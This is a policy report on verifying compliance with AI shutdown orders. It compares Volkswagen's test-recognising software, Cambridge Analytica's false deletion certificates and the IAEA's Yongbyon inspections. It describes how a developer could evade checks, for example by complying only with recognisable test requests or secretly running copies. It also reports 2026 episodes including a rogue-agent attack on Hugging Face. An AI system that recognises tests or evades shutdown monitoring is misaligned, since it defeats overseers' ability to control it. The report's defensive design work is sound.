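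Trade secrets are a smaller obstacle than developers may suggest. Power readings reveal little about how a model works, and hashes reveal almost nothing. Recomputation is more sensitive because it requires the weights and customers' requests, but an audit room on the developer's premises can protect both. The monitoring equipment creates a separate risk, since a tap handles unencrypted traffic and a badly designed one would make spying much easier.

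If a detector with an error rate of 0.6 per cent checked each of the Oregon site's 1,000 racks once an hour, it would raise about 140 false alarms a day. The regulator could ignore brief alarms and respond only when one rack set off several in a row, but it would then miss a copy that ran for only a few minutes. Recomputation should produce far fewer false alarms, although a faulty chip or a wrongly recorded software version can still cause a mismatch. Cankaya argues that the two sides must agree beforehand on how to investigate a mismatch, because the system would do little to deter an operator that could blame every anomaly on a malfunction.

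That agreement is one of many things that must be in place before an order is given. Officials cannot wait for an emergency to install taps or rack meters, since Cankaya allows weeks or months for fitting them to existing sites. A detector that recognises declared work needs several days of recordings from normal operation. Exact recomputation works only if the developer was already recording software versions and how many requests its chips handled together.

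The AI Kill Switch Act would have CISA write rules, and CISA could include the cheaper preparations in them. Rack meters are ordinary equipment, and the records for recomputation add very little to what a large developer already stores. Sealed perimeters and audit rooms are not ready to be legally required, but a developer and a regulator could try them on one group of chips. The agent fleet would be a good place to start because outside tests cannot reach it.

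## Two false assurances: Volkswagen's recall and Cambridge Analytica's deleted data

Most of the equipment for monitoring data centres is not yet in place, so for some time regulators will depend on the developer's confirmation and any evidence that contradicts it. There is no public case of a regulator disproving an AI developer's confirmation of a shutdown, but official records describe in detail two similar assurances from companies in other industries that turned out to be wrong. Volkswagen recalled polluting cars and promised that new software would fix them, and the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica certified that it had deleted data about Facebook users.

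### Cars that recognised the test

US law limits how much nitrogen oxide, a harmful gas, a new car may emit. Before selling a model, a manufacturer has to show in a laboratory test that the model meets the limit. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed this test, in which the car stands on rollers while a driver follows a fixed schedule of speeds that every manufacturer knows in advance.

In 2014, researchers at West Virginia University, working with the nonprofit International Council on Clean Transportation, put measuring equipment in diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads. The Volkswagens emitted far more nitrogen oxide than the law allowed. DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations* notes that emissions were high with both exhaust-cleaning systems Volkswagen used, so a faulty part in one of them was unlikely to be the cause.

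When the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the California Air Resources Board (CARB) asked Volkswagen to explain, the company blamed technical problems and unexpected driving conditions, according to the formal letters the agencies sent it in September 2015. In December 2014 it recalled about half a million US cars and said that new software would solve the problem.

From May 2015, CARB checked the repair itself by testing cars with the new software, and found that their emissions on the road had fallen somewhat but were still much too high. It then designed its own laboratory test, which repeated one part of the standard test over and over. The car's emissions rose as this test went on, although the same car could pass the standard test.

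EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* explains that the cars' software detected emissions tests and turned the full controls on only during them. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount. The software could recognise a test because laboratory conditions differ from road driving in predictable ways; for example, the wheels turn for twenty minutes while the steering wheel hardly moves. The researchers' road tests and CARB's altered schedule worked because Volkswagen had not chosen the conditions and its software was not designed to recognise them.

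Even then, the company offered other explanations for CARB's results. It admitted the cause in September 2015, after the two agencies made clear they would not approve its 2016 diesel models until it explained the emissions. On 18 September the agencies announced the violation, which covered four-cylinder diesels from model years 2009 to 2015, according to CARB's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*. NACS's *EPA Will Road Test All New Vehicles to Check Emissions* puts the number of these cars in the United States at roughly 482,000.

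The admission was incomplete. The agencies then tested Volkswagen's larger engines, and on 2 November EPA issued a second notice, about 3-litre diesels. CARB's *Air Resources Board notifies Volkswagen about additional diesel engine violations* lists the models involved, including a Porsche and several Audis. Officials at Audi, which made the engines, then admitted that they contained three undisclosed control devices. CARB's *Air Resources Board orders Volkswagen, Audi & Porsche to draft recall plan* extended the finding to all 3-litre diesels from model years 2009 to 2015. In January 2016 CARB rejected a new repair plan for the smaller engines, and its chair, Mary Nichols, accused Volkswagen of having "continued and compounded the lie" (CARB's *Air Resources Board rejects VW 2-liter diesel recall plan*).

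### From car tests to model tests

An AI developer that recognised officials' test requests could do as Volkswagen did and comply only when tested, so the requests should look like ordinary ones. A shutdown drill on an agreed date has the same weakness as the standard laboratory test, because the developer knows when it is being tested.

CARB's retest of the repaired cars is the most useful part of the case for a regulator. Suppose the developer with sites in Ohio and Oregon admits that it overlooked a pool of chips in Oregon, and reports the next day that it has switched the pool off. CARB's example suggests that officials should check the pool again, using a different method from the one that first found the problem, even though the developer has admitted the mistake and named a cause. The 3-litre engines are a reason to examine the developer's related models and other sites next, because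 a developer that has given one wrong account of its machines may have given others.

The two agencies also controlled approval of the next year's cars, which Volkswagen needed. Officials who have suspended a model have similar leverage if the developer wants the model back. They can refuse to lift the order until the developer explains every discrepancy in its records, without first having to prove that it lied.

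The comparison is weaker for sampling. Every car of a given model and year left the factory with much the same software, so tests on a handful were good evidence about thousands of others. Copies of an AI model also share the same weights, but the developer can stop some copies and leave others running. Researchers could also borrow or rent a Volkswagen without asking the company, whereas outsiders can't rent the agents a developer runs internally.

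Cars were easier to test, because an instrument in the exhaust pipe measures nitrogen oxide directly, whereas an AI tester usually has to infer from text which model wrote an answer. Even so, the Volkswagen case took well over a year, from the publication of the road tests in spring 2014 to the admission in September 2015. For most of that time, the agencies had good evidence of excess emissions but no proof of the cause. In an AI emergency, officials would need to act on similar evidence, such as an unexplained answer from a suspended model, and investigate the cause later.

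### The deletion certificates

In 2014 Aleksandr Kogan, a University of Cambridge academic, ran a personality quiz on Facebook. About 320,000 people took it while logged in. The quiz collected data about them and their Facebook friends, up to 87 million people in all, according to *Investigation into the use of data analytics in political campaigns* (2018), a report by the UK's data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO). Kogan's company sold data and personality predictions about some 30 million Americans to SCL Elections, which traded as Cambridge Analytica and worked on US election campaigns.

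The Guardian reported the arrangement on 11 December 2015. Facebook removed Kogan's app and asked everyone who had received the data to delete it and certify that they had done so. According to Facebook (2018), Cambridge Analytica, its former contractor Christopher Wylie, and Kogan all gave that assurance.

The company was still deleting the data long after it had promised to. The ICO's final account, a letter to Parliament (ICO, 2020), says that staff searched the company's servers by keyword in early 2016 and deleted what they found. *DRL v Nix* (Moulder, 2024), a High Court judgment on the company's collapse, records that SCL confirmed to Facebook in March 2017 that it held no data from Kogan's company. On about 3 April, SCL's chief executive, Alexander Nix, signed a certificate that the data had been "permanently deleted and destroyed from both active and redundant storage". The ICO found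 that at around the same time employees were running scripts to delete more of the data from backup files, Amazon's cloud and linked databases, one of which was named "kogan_import". If these dates are right, the March confirmation was wrong when SCL gave it.

Nix may have believed what he signed. An executive seldom searches the servers personally, and the ICO found that staff were confused about how well the deletion had worked. A certificate can therefore be untrue because someone lied or because nobody checked, and it reads the same in both cases. Similarly, if an AI developer's chief executive signs a confirmation after a phone call with one engineer, it is evidence of what the engineer believed.

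There is no public sign that Facebook inspected any servers before it accepted the certificates. The ICO concluded that Facebook had not done enough to make sure those who held the data took timely action, including deletion (Pinsent Masons). It fined Facebook £500,000, the most the old law allowed, for this and other failings. Facebook eventually paid without admitting liability (ITPro, *Facebook agrees to pay £500,000 ICO fine*).

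A certificate is easy to sign, and the signatory may never be punished if it is false. SCL and Nix were both penalized, but neither penalty was for the certificate. SCL was fined £18,000 for disobeying an ICO order about one American professor's request for his own data. The ICO had also wanted to fine the company substantially for misusing the Facebook data, but the company had gone into administration, a form of insolvency, and its creditors would have borne the cost. Nix accepted a seven-year ban on serving as a company director, in an undertaking that referred to his offering potentially unethical services to clients.

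The AI Kill Switch Act's fines are far larger, but the chance of discovery still matters as much as the amount. Suppose a developer's model earns $10 billion a year, and after a shutdown order the developer secretly keeps a tenth of that business running for 30 days. It earns about $82 million and risks a maximum fine of $600 million. If the developer thinks it has a 10 per cent chance of getting caught, the expected fine is only $60 million, so falsely confirming the shutdown is profitable. It stops being profitable once the chance of discovery passes about 14 per cent. This calculation leaves out prison and lost reputation, which alone would deter many executives. But it suggests that even modest checks can change a developer's decision, while a certificate that nobody checks hardly affects it.

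### Sixteen days from demand to search

By early 2018 the ICO had been investigating Cambridge Analytica for about a year. The judge who later granted the search warrant set out the two sides' letters in his ruling, *The Information Commissioner's Office -v- SCL Elections Ltd* (Leonard, 2018), which is the source of most of the dates below.

| March 2018 | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 | The ICO demands access to the company's office at noon on the 15th |
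| 14 | The company replies that it holds no data from Kogan's company and needs time to collect documents |
| 15 | It promises the documents by the 29th |
| 16 | The ICO refuses to wait and demands entry on the 21st; Facebook suspends the company's accounts |
| 17 | Newspapers and Channel 4 News publish Wylie's account |
| 19 | Facebook's forensic team enters the office and withdraws; the Information Commissioner announces on television that she will seek a warrant |
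| 20 | The company promises not to delete or remove anything while the two sides negotiate |
| 23 | The judge grants the warrant in the evening, and the search begins at 8 pm |

The law then in force made much of this delay unavoidable. The ICO normally had to give seven days' written notice, let the company refuse, and allow it to argue its case before a judge. The application first went to a High Court judge, but the parties then agreed that the law gave the power to judges of a different rank. ICLR's *Weekly Notes* (2018), a legal bulletin, called the wait "somewhat alarming" and asked what would happen to the data in the meantime.

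The ICO could have asked for a warrant without notice, which the law allowed in urgent cases or where a warning would defeat the purpose of the search. Leonard noted that the ICO did not try. It may have judged that surprise was no longer possible, since the company had known of the investigation since 2017. But the notice still gave anyone who wanted to destroy evidence more than two weeks to do it, and the company promised only on the thirteenth day not to delete anything.

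A refusal to admit inspectors is not proof of guilt. In the later High Court case, the judge rejected the investors' argument that Nix had harmed the company by obstructing the ICO. A&O Shearman's *English judgment shines light on ICO investigation into Cambridge Analytica* reports that she found the company had good reason to resist a wide search with no clear limits. An AI developer ordered to open all its systems could object on the same grounds. Officials would be more likely to get in quickly if they asked for specific things, such as the job scheduler's records for Monday afternoon and read-only access to the machines in Oregon.

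A sixteen-day wait for inspectors would be far too long after an AI shutdown order, because the developer could delete logs, or restart the model and stop it again, before they arrived. The Kill Switch Act's duty to preserve evidence would help. Facebook gave Cambridge Analytica the opposite instruction, to delete the data, and nobody first recorded what the company held or where. Investigators who arrived two years later therefore had no list to compare with what was left.

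### The auditors who had to leave

Facebook tried to check the certificates before the ICO could. On 19 March 2018 it announced that it had hired the digital forensics firm Stroz Friedberg and that Cambridge Analytica had agreed to give the firm complete access to its servers. The auditors were in Cambridge Analytica's London office that evening but stopped when the ICO asked them to, according to Facebook's *Pursuing Forensic Audits to Investigate Cambridge Analytica Claims* (2018).

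The ICO's reason was that such a search could compromise a regulatory investigation. Legal IT Insider's *ICO seeks warrant to access Cambridge Analytica systems* (2018) reproduces its statement. Opening a file can change the record of when someone last used it, and ordinary work on a computer can overwrite traces of deleted data. If a private team has handled the machines first, the company can later blame the team for anything suspicious. Facebook also had an interest in the result, because the ICO was investigating its conduct as well.

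However, the auditors who were asked to leave had Cambridge Analytica's consent and were in the building four days before the ICO's search. If they had only copied the disks, under an ICO official's supervision, the copies would have shown whether anything changed during those four days. Facebook also lost its chance to check, and was still hoping for access to the servers after the ICO fined it (Good Morning America).

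After an AI shutdown, a private investigator could easily arrive before the regulator. The cloud platform might want to check whether its machines were still running the suspended model, or the developer might hire an outside evaluator to support its confirmation of the shutdown. Officials could avoid conflict by agreeing beforehand what these investigators may do before the regulator arrives. Saving logs, copying disks and witnessing the state of the machines would be safe if the investigators recorded each step. Searching the originals, restarting programs and interviewing engineers should wait. This would work less well if the model were still doing harm, because stopping it would then matter more than preserving a perfect record.

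### What the search established

ICO officers searched the office until three in the morning on 24 March and later searched other premises under a second warrant. They took phones, laptops, tablets, storage devices, servers and financial records. At one location they found disconnected and physically damaged servers, which specialists examined component by component. The ICO did not report who had damaged them or when.

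Across its investigation, which also covered political parties and other companies, the ICO reviewed 42 laptops and computers, 31 servers, 700 terabytes of data and more than 300,000 documents. People handed over some of this voluntarily. At the busiest point, more than 40 investigators worked on the case full time. The ICO published its main findings in November 2018, more than seven months after the search, and finished in October 2020, about two and a half years after the search. Members of Parliament had expected a full report on the seized servers, and at a House of Commons hearing one of them asked the Commissioner why they had received a letter instead.

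The ICO confirmed that the company had failed to delete all the Facebook data in good time, despite assuring others that it had. Employees told investigators that some models built from the data might also have survived. The Commissioner also found data in personal Gmail accounts and on servers, as well as what appeared to be excerpts of Kogan's data at various stages of processing. Kogan had shared data with two universities and with Wylie's own company.

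It is less clear how much data Cambridge Analytica still held after Nix signed the certificate. The ICO collected material from many people, so an excerpt in its collection may not have come from the company's servers. Investigators could not always tell whether data came from Kogan's app, and some of the devices were encrypted or damaged. In its final letter, the ICO did not accuse Nix of knowing that the certificate was false, or state that a complete copy of the data survived. Journalists were right to doubt the assurances in March 2018, but the ICO could not establish exactly what data remained, even after the most thorough search a data-protection regulator had ever made.

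The ICO then asked the people it had contacted to certify that they had deleted their own copies. An earlier assurance of deletion had proved false, but a regulator cannot seize every computer that might hold a copy. By then, the ICO at least knew where many of the copies had been, so it could ask specific people about specific data. In the United States, a proposed 2019 FTC settlement required Kogan and Nix to delete the data and any work derived from it. A government would have the same difficulty confirming deletion if it ordered a developer to delete a model's weights and every version trained from them.

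An order to stop running a model is easier to check than an order to delete data, because running a model leaves far more physical traces than storing a database. Any surviving copy of the Facebook data was a breach, even on a forgotten laptop, whereas a developer under a shutdown order may keep the weights, and officials need to know only whether anyone ran them. But the ICO's search also suggests that forensic review can be slow. A developer's logs could be much larger than the 700 terabytes that the ICO collected, and investigators who copied everything before reading any of it might take months to find one restart in Oregon. They should start with the logs from the hours after two o'clock on Monday.

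### Who noticed first

In both cases, others noticed the problem before regulators did. University researchers measured Volkswagen's emissions, and journalists exposed Cambridge Analytica with the help of insiders. The ICO reported that whistleblowers and former employees sometimes made it reconsider evidence it already had from the organisations under investigation.

Wylie shows how useful an imperfect witness can be. He had worked for SCL Elections for about seven months and had left with confidential information that he meant to use in a rival business. By Facebook's account, he had himself certified that he had destroyed the data. He had last seen the company's copy in September 2014, more than a year before Facebook asked for its deletion, so he could not know whether it had survived. Cambridge Analytica's side used these weaknesses against him. Moulder's High Court judgment includes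 an email of 16 March 2018 in which the company's lawyer described telling Facebook that the story was a disgruntled employee's fantasy. The lawyer added that cooperating would make it easier to "bat off the request for a data audit".

But Wylie knew how the company had stored the data. He explained in his statement to the court that the company had used several names for it on the servers and that fragments were probably spread over many tables. Investigators who searched for one file called "Facebook" would have missed them. Leonard granted the warrant without deciding whether Wylie or the company was right, because the data had probably once been there and traces might remain even if the company had erased it.

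Wylie's information was years old when it reached the public, but an engineer at an AI developer could give officials the same kind of help much sooner. The engineer might know that the agent fleet was still running under the name of an old research project, and which records would prove it. Officials could check this within an hour without relying on the engineer's honesty or motives. For a tip to arrive the same afternoon, employees need to know before the emergency whom to call and that the law will protect them. California's SB 53 protects some employees who report catastrophic risks from AI. A shutdown law could extend that protection to anyone who reports a false confirmation, including the cloud platform's staff, who have less to lose if the developer's shares fall.

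However, officials should not infer much from employees' silence. Volkswagen sold cars with the illegal software from the 2009 model year onwards, and many engineers must have worked on them, but the first public evidence came from outsiders about five years later.

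## The inspection of North Korea's reactor shutdown in 2007

Volkswagen's regulators and Facebook each received an assurance and found out much later that it was wrong. By contrast, when North Korea shut down its nuclear complex at Yongbyon in July 2007, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks how countries use nuclear material, arrived the same day. The agency kept a team in the country for 21 months.

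Yongbyon had a small reactor that produced plutonium, which can be used in nuclear weapons, and a reprocessing plant that separated the plutonium from the used fuel. North Korea expelled the IAEA's inspectors at the end of 2002 and tested a nuclear device in October 2006. On 13 February 2007, it agreed with China, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States to shut down and seal Yongbyon within 60 days and invite the inspectors back. In return it would receive 50,000 tons of fuel oil, according to the text in Nautilus Institute's *Initial Actions for the Implementation of the Joint Statement* (2007). North Korea missed the April deadline during a dispute over $25 million of its money at a bank in Macau, according to World Nuclear News' *North Korea's Yongbyon reactor shut down*.

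### Three days to confirm the shutdown

An IAEA team spent four days in North Korea in late June agreeing on what inspectors could do. Mail & Guardian's *N Korea agrees nuclear-arms shutdown steps* (2007) describes an 11-part understanding. Inspectors could enter every facility at Yongbyon, install monitoring devices, and check and photograph the design of the closed plants. North Korea would also tell them before changing a plant's design or status.

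Ten inspectors reached Yongbyon on 14 July, and officials told them that North Korea had shut down five installations that day. On 16 July the IAEA's head, Mohamed ElBaradei, told reporters that his inspectors had verified the reactor's shutdown the day before (The Washington Times (2007)). On 17 July the agency confirmed that all five installations were shut down, according to the IAEA's *Application of Safeguards in the Democratic People's Republic of Korea (DPRK)* (2007), which also describes how inspectors monitored each one afterwards.

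| Installation | Monitoring after 17 July |
|---|---|
| Fuel fabrication plant | Seals and cameras, photographs, access to any part of the plant |
| Reprocessing plant | The same, with radiation monitors on the main equipment |
| Small reactor | The same, with radiation monitors on the core and the routes for moving used fuel |
| Unfinished 50-megawatt reactor | Photographs and periodic visits |
| Unfinished 200-megawatt reactor at Taechon | Photographs and periodic visits |

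Two of the five installations were unfinished reactors where nobody had done any construction work since 2002, which made the task easier. Albright's *North Korean Plutonium Production* (1994) estimates that the small reactor produced about 25 megawatts of heat when running. An operator would struggle to hide that much heat from inspectors standing beside the reactor. The IAEA's report does not describe the measurements behind the announcement.

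North Korea also had a reason to help, since it wanted the oil. The team's leader, Adel Tolba, reported "complete cooperation" after the first two weeks (Harmsen, 2007, *UN Nuclear Inspectors Say North Korea Is Cooperating*).

### Seals, cameras and repeat visits

The inspectors first identified the essential equipment in each working plant. They could then concentrate on the equipment North Korea would need to restart production.

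A seal typically closes a wire around a valve, door or container, so that nobody can open it without breaking the seal or the wire. Inspectors record each seal's unique marks beforehand so that they can recognise a replacement. An intact seal is good evidence that the door stayed shut. If the seal is broken, somebody opened the door, but a simple seal doesn't record who did it, when, or what they removed. It also provides no evidence about a second entrance. Inspectors learn of a break only when they return, unless the seal can send a signal.

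A camera can show when something happened and who was there. If it takes a picture every ten minutes, an act that lasts four minutes has a 40 per cent chance of appearing in a picture, while one that lasts an hour will appear in about six. Moving highly radioactive fuel is slow work with heavy machinery, so short gaps between pictures matter little at a reactor. The camera still misses whatever happens outside its view, and it needs light, power and storage. In August 1993, during an earlier dispute, North Korea was willing to admit inspectors only to change the cameras' tapes and batteries, according to the UN Security Council's *Note by the Secretary-General* (1993). The IAEA's *Fact Sheet On DPRK Nuclear Safeguards* (2003) records that by December the agency's head was warning that such limited checks no longer provided meaningful assurance.

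The devices work best together. A camera facing a sealed door can show when the seal broke, and a radiation monitor can detect passing fuel even if someone has covered the lens. On repeat visits, inspectors check the seals, maintain the cameras and look at places where neither is practical. In North Korea, they could visit Taechon less often because its unfinished reactor was not going to start producing plutonium within a few months. They last went there four months before they left the country in April 2009, whereas they had access to the small reactor until the day before they left, according to the IAEA's *Application des garanties en République populaire démocratique de Corée* (2011).

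This monitoring allowed the IAEA to confirm that the Yongbyon plant did no reprocessing, and so separated no more plutonium, between July 2007 and April 2009. The arrangement did not cover accounting for nuclear material, so inspectors could not establish how much plutonium North Korea already had.

### What the samples revealed in 1992

North Korea had given the IAEA a figure for its plutonium once before, in 1992, when it declared that it had separated about 100 grams from a few damaged fuel rods in a single operation in 1990. Inspectors took samples from the plutonium, the waste and the sealed cabinets, called glove boxes, in which workers handled the purified metal and its compounds. Laboratories in Europe and the United States then analysed the samples.

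One test used radioactive decay as a clock. Plutonium-241 slowly turns into americium-241, and half of it does so in about 14.3 years. Purifying plutonium removes the americium, so the clock starts again at zero. If *t* is the number of years since purification, the number of americium atoms for each remaining plutonium-241 atom is approximately

*R* = 2^(*t*/14.3) − 1.

After one, two and three years, there are about 5, 10 and 16 americium atoms for every 100 of plutonium-241. If North Korea had purified plutonium only in 1990, all the material should have been the same age, but by Albright's account the results pointed to separate operations in 1989, 1990 and 1991.

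A second test compared the proportion of plutonium-240 in the plutonium product and in the waste. This proportion depends on how long the fuel was in the reactor, so it should have been the same in product and waste from the same rods. It was different, which implied that North Korea had processed other fuel too. North Korea replied that waste from a small experiment in 1975 had mixed with the newer waste. Some US and IAEA officials thought this might explain a few of the discrepancies, but it could not explain the measurements from the glove boxes.

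The samples were strong evidence that the declaration was false, but they could not establish the true amount, because a trace on the wall of a glove box has the same proportions whether a gram or a kilogram passed through. In January 1993 the IAEA told North Korea that it could not rule out additional plutonium, "grams or kilograms", according to the *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993). If the extra plutonium came from a research reactor, it was probably a few tens of grams at most. If it came from the small reactor at Yongbyon, it could have been several kilograms, and Albright's upper estimate was enough for one or perhaps two weapons.

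To narrow the range, inspectors needed to examine two suspected waste sites and the fuel still in the reactor. North Korea refused access to the sites, saying they were military. In May 1994 it began unloading the reactor, working around the clock with a new machine. The IAEA had wanted to choose a few hundred rods from known positions, because their condition would show whether this was the reactor's original fuel. North Korea offered to let inspectors sample the rods after moving them to a storage pond, but by then nobody would have known where in the reactor each rod had been.

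An auditor checking an AI shutdown could also prove that the developer's confirmation was false without learning how much the model had been used. If a disk in Oregon contained three answers that the suspended model wrote after two o'clock, they would disprove the developer's statement, but the auditor would need complete request logs to find out whether the model had answered three requests or three million. The auditor would also need a record of which machine each disk came from, because unlabelled disks would present much the same problem as the rods in the pond.

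### The inspectors are told to leave

In September 2008 North Korea asked the IAEA to remove its seals and cameras from the reprocessing plant. The inspectors finished on the 24th and lost access to the plant the same day. On 9 October North Korea also barred them from the other installations, but it readmitted them to the three main plants four days later. The IAEA's *Application des garanties en République populaire démocratique de Corée (RPDC)* (2009) gives these dates and those of the final break in April 2009. On 14 April, after the UN Security Council condemned a North Korean rocket launch, the government ended all cooperation with the IAEA. The inspectors removed their seals and disconnected the cameras the next day, and left the country on the 16th. On 25 April North Korea announced that it had resumed reprocessing.

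The monitoring made it hard for North Korea to restart the plants in secret. It had to expel the inspectors first, and other governments knew about the expulsion at once. But a seal can only show that someone has entered, and the IAEA had no power to keep the plants closed.

Losing the monitoring also left a lasting gap in the evidence. In December 2002, when an earlier freeze collapsed, North Korea cut the seals, including those protecting more than 8,000 used fuel rods. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of Safeguards in the Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2002), inspectors would have to measure the material again to restore "continuity of knowledge", an unbroken record of where it had been. New seals would not show what had happened in the meantime. North Korea later announced that it had reprocessed all the rods by the end of June 2003.

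A national regulator has more power over a company than the IAEA had over North Korea. It can ask a court to let its inspectors back in, or order a cloud platform to disconnect the developer's machines. But it has much less time, because a developer can restart a stored model in minutes, whereas North Korea expected in December 2002 to need one to two months to restart its reactor. The regulator should therefore decide before an emergency what it will do if its monitoring stops, and who can authorise that response at night.

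### Sites outside the agreement

In November 2010 North Korea showed visitors, including the American nuclear scientist Siegfried Hecker, a plant for enriching uranium. Enriched uranium can be used to make a nuclear weapon without a plutonium-producing reactor. The visitors saw about 2,000 centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium, in a building at Yongbyon's fuel fabrication plant. The IAEA concluded that North Korea had converted the building after the inspectors left in April 2009.

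The inspectors had therefore not overlooked this plant. But North Korea had installed its 2,000 centrifuges in 19 months, which suggests that it had already developed the technology elsewhere. The United States had alleged a secret enrichment programme in 2002. The 2007 arrangement covered only the named installations, so inspectors had no means of looking for such a programme. In October 2008, American and North Korean negotiators discussed wider terms, but these still allowed visits to undeclared sites only by "mutual consent", according to a US fact sheet republished by the Acronym Institute. Carlson points out in a report for the website 38 North that the IAEA has only the powers that the parties agree to give it.

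Satellite images can help because they can be taken without the country's permission. The Jordan Times' *North Korea appeared to resume plutonium production this year* (2016) reports that the IAEA inferred activity at the reprocessing plant from deliveries of chemical tanks and the operation of a steam plant. In 2020 the agency judged it "almost certain" that the small reactor had been off since December 2018, and the lack of steam at the reprocessing plant suggested that this plant was idle too (WDEZ).

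Old satellite images are also useful. In early ones, one of the suspected waste sites of 1992 was a two-storey building. Later images showed two trenches leading to it from the reprocessing plant, and only one storey was visible because someone had piled earth around the lower floor. Inspectors who visited in September 1992, before they received this intelligence, saw only an ordinary one-storey building.

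Satellites are much less useful for monitoring activities that fit under an ordinary roof and give off little heat. The IAEA learned what was inside the enrichment plant by interviewing Hecker, and without access to it, the agency could not confirm whether the centrifuges were working.

### From reactors to models

A reactor is large, hot and fixed in place, and building another takes years. Model weights are harder to track because a developer can copy them and leave the original intact. One of the IAEA's main methods, measuring nuclear material and checking whether any is missing, would therefore not work for weights. Inspectors would do better to count chips, which a developer cannot duplicate.

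A baseline inventory would also be useful for verifying an AI shutdown. In July 2007 inspectors photographed the plants and compared them with what they knew from before 2002. They found that North Korea had added equipment to the reprocessing plant, including a production line for plutonium metal. A similar record of every rack, network cable and storage system at the developer's Oregon site would help officials notice a new cable leading to a rack that was supposed to be off.

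Seals would also work on some AI equipment. An intact seal on the power connection of a disconnected rack would be good evidence that the rack had stayed off, if it had no other supply. A seal on the disks holding the preserved weights would show whether anyone had removed the disks, but not whether someone had copied the weights earlier. Seals would not help with machines that continue to run permitted models, so officials would need the network taps and rack meters proposed for data centres. These would have to report every minute or so, because a visit every few weeks could miss hundreds of short restarts.

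Access is the most important practice to settle in advance. The inspectors needed only three days to confirm the shutdown, but they arrived five months after the February agreement. Funding had not been settled either. On 9 July, ElBaradei told the IAEA's board that the work would cost €1.7 million in 2007 and €2.2 million in 2008, and that the agency had not budgeted for it (*Introductory Statement to the Board of Governors*, 2007). The European Union, Japan and the United States later paid or pledged contributions.

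An AI regulator could write similar terms into its rules before any emergency, including access to every part of a listed site and advance notice of changes to the equipment. It should also have the right to visit an unlisted site when it has evidence to justify the visit, a right that the inspectors at Yongbyon lacked.

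## How long the checks take and which should come first

Inspectors at Yongbyon confirmed the shutdown within three days of the announcement. Nobody searched Cambridge Analytica's computers until almost a year after its deletion certificate. No government has publicly confirmed that Anthropic or OpenAI switched off the models involved in the 2026 episodes.

The table compares the five cases. Times run from the order or demand, with two exceptions. Nobody ordered OpenAI to stop, so its times start on the day it blocked the test. Volkswagen's times start with the publication of the road tests.

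| Case | Claimed compliance | First outside evidence | Official verification | Who controlled the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2026 | 3½ hours | 4 hours | None made public | Anthropic and the cloud companies, though any customer could try Fable |
| OpenAI, 2026 | 8 days | None made public | None made public | OpenAI |
| Volkswagen, 2014–15 | About 7 months | Already available | About 12 months to the first retests, 16 to the admission | Volkswagen held the software, but anyone could test a car |
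| Cambridge Analytica, 2015–18 | About 15 months | About 27 months | About 35 months | The company, until the ICO seized its equipment |
| Yongbyon, 2007 | 5 months | A day after the claim | Three days after the claim | North Korea, then the IAEA as well |

The check at Yongbyon was quick partly because a running reactor is hard to hide, but mainly because the inspectors had agreed on their access two weeks earlier and were on site on the day of the shutdown. In the Volkswagen and Cambridge Analytica cases, officials began checking months after the company gave its assurance.

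OpenAI's eight days end on 28 July, when OpenAI (2026) announced that it had "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted" its research model. The company found the model family's last running checkpoint the next day.

### Three separate delays

Delays occur before officials issue an order, between the developer's confirmation that it has shut the model down and verification of that claim, and before the model may restart. Faster verification shortens only some of these delays.

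Checks on compliance would not have shortened the delay before an order could be given in July 2026. Tom's Hardware reports that Hugging Face ended the attack on its systems two days after detecting it, which was still days before OpenAI knew whose agents were responsible. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. A regulator could not have ordered OpenAI to stop the agents while nobody knew they were OpenAI's. Better monitoring is the remedy for this kind of delay. For example, OpenAI requires staff to pause a test unless they can dismiss a severe alert within 30 minutes.

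Verification slows the emergency response only if officials wait for the results before taking the next step. If the developer has truthfully confirmed the shutdown, the model stays off while officials check. If the confirmation is false, the harm continues because the model is still running, but officials can act to stop it before they have proof.

The developer with sites in Ohio and Oregon receives its order at noon on Monday and confirms the shutdown at two o'clock. In this example, outside tests take 20 minutes, the cloud platform needs four hours to produce its records, and inspectors need two days to reach Oregon. If officials start at two o'clock and finish each check before beginning the next, the inspectors arrive at 6:20 on Wednesday evening. If they start all three checks when the developer receives the order, the inspectors arrive at noon that day. Starting early also lets officials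 see when the model stops answering and preserve logs that might disappear by Wednesday.

Published accounts, including one by DW, attribute the 18-day suspension of Anthropic's models to negotiations and new safeguards, not to checks on whether the models had been off. Officials could have inspected machines and read logs during those 18 days without keeping the models off any longer.

A full forensic review might not fit into such a period. The ICO published its main findings on Cambridge Analytica more than seven months after its search. If a model that earns $10 billion a year stayed off for seven months, its developer would lose about $5.8 billion in revenue, and customers would lose the service. Officials should therefore decide which questions the developer must answer before a restart, such as whether the repair works and whether any copy ran during the suspension. The rest of the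 investigation should continue afterwards.

### Start together, act on the fastest result

It makes sense to run the fastest checks first and act on each result as it arrives. Nobody has tried the whole sequence on an AI developer, so most of the times below are estimates.

| Check | Time to a useful result | Basis for the time | What a bad result could justify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside tests | Minutes | A monitor tried Fable every five minutes in June 2026 | An immediate demand for an explanation, and closure of the endpoint |
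| Cloud companies' records and network data | Hours | Estimate, with no trial | An order to stop particular machines, and a destination for inspectors |
| Inspectors | Days | Estimate for AI; three days at Yongbyon | Disconnecting and sealing racks |
| Forensic review | Weeks | Estimate, based on companies' reviews of their own systems | Fines, prosecution and stricter conditions for a restart |

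Outside tests are quick only if officials have prepared them. In June, the web-hosting company Netlify posted a notice that requests were failing 11 hours after the order, according to Pingoru's copy. An official with an account could have got the same evidence in a minute. Harder tests also fit into this stage, since 20 accounts that each send a probe every ten seconds can send 2,000 in about 17 minutes. That is enough to look for a leak of one request in a hundred, even if the identification test makes some mistakes.

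The developer's own website is weaker evidence, because a company can change a page without shutting anything down. The Miami Herald's *The White House asks Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 days after release* reports that Claude's landing page showed the model as unavailable within hours.

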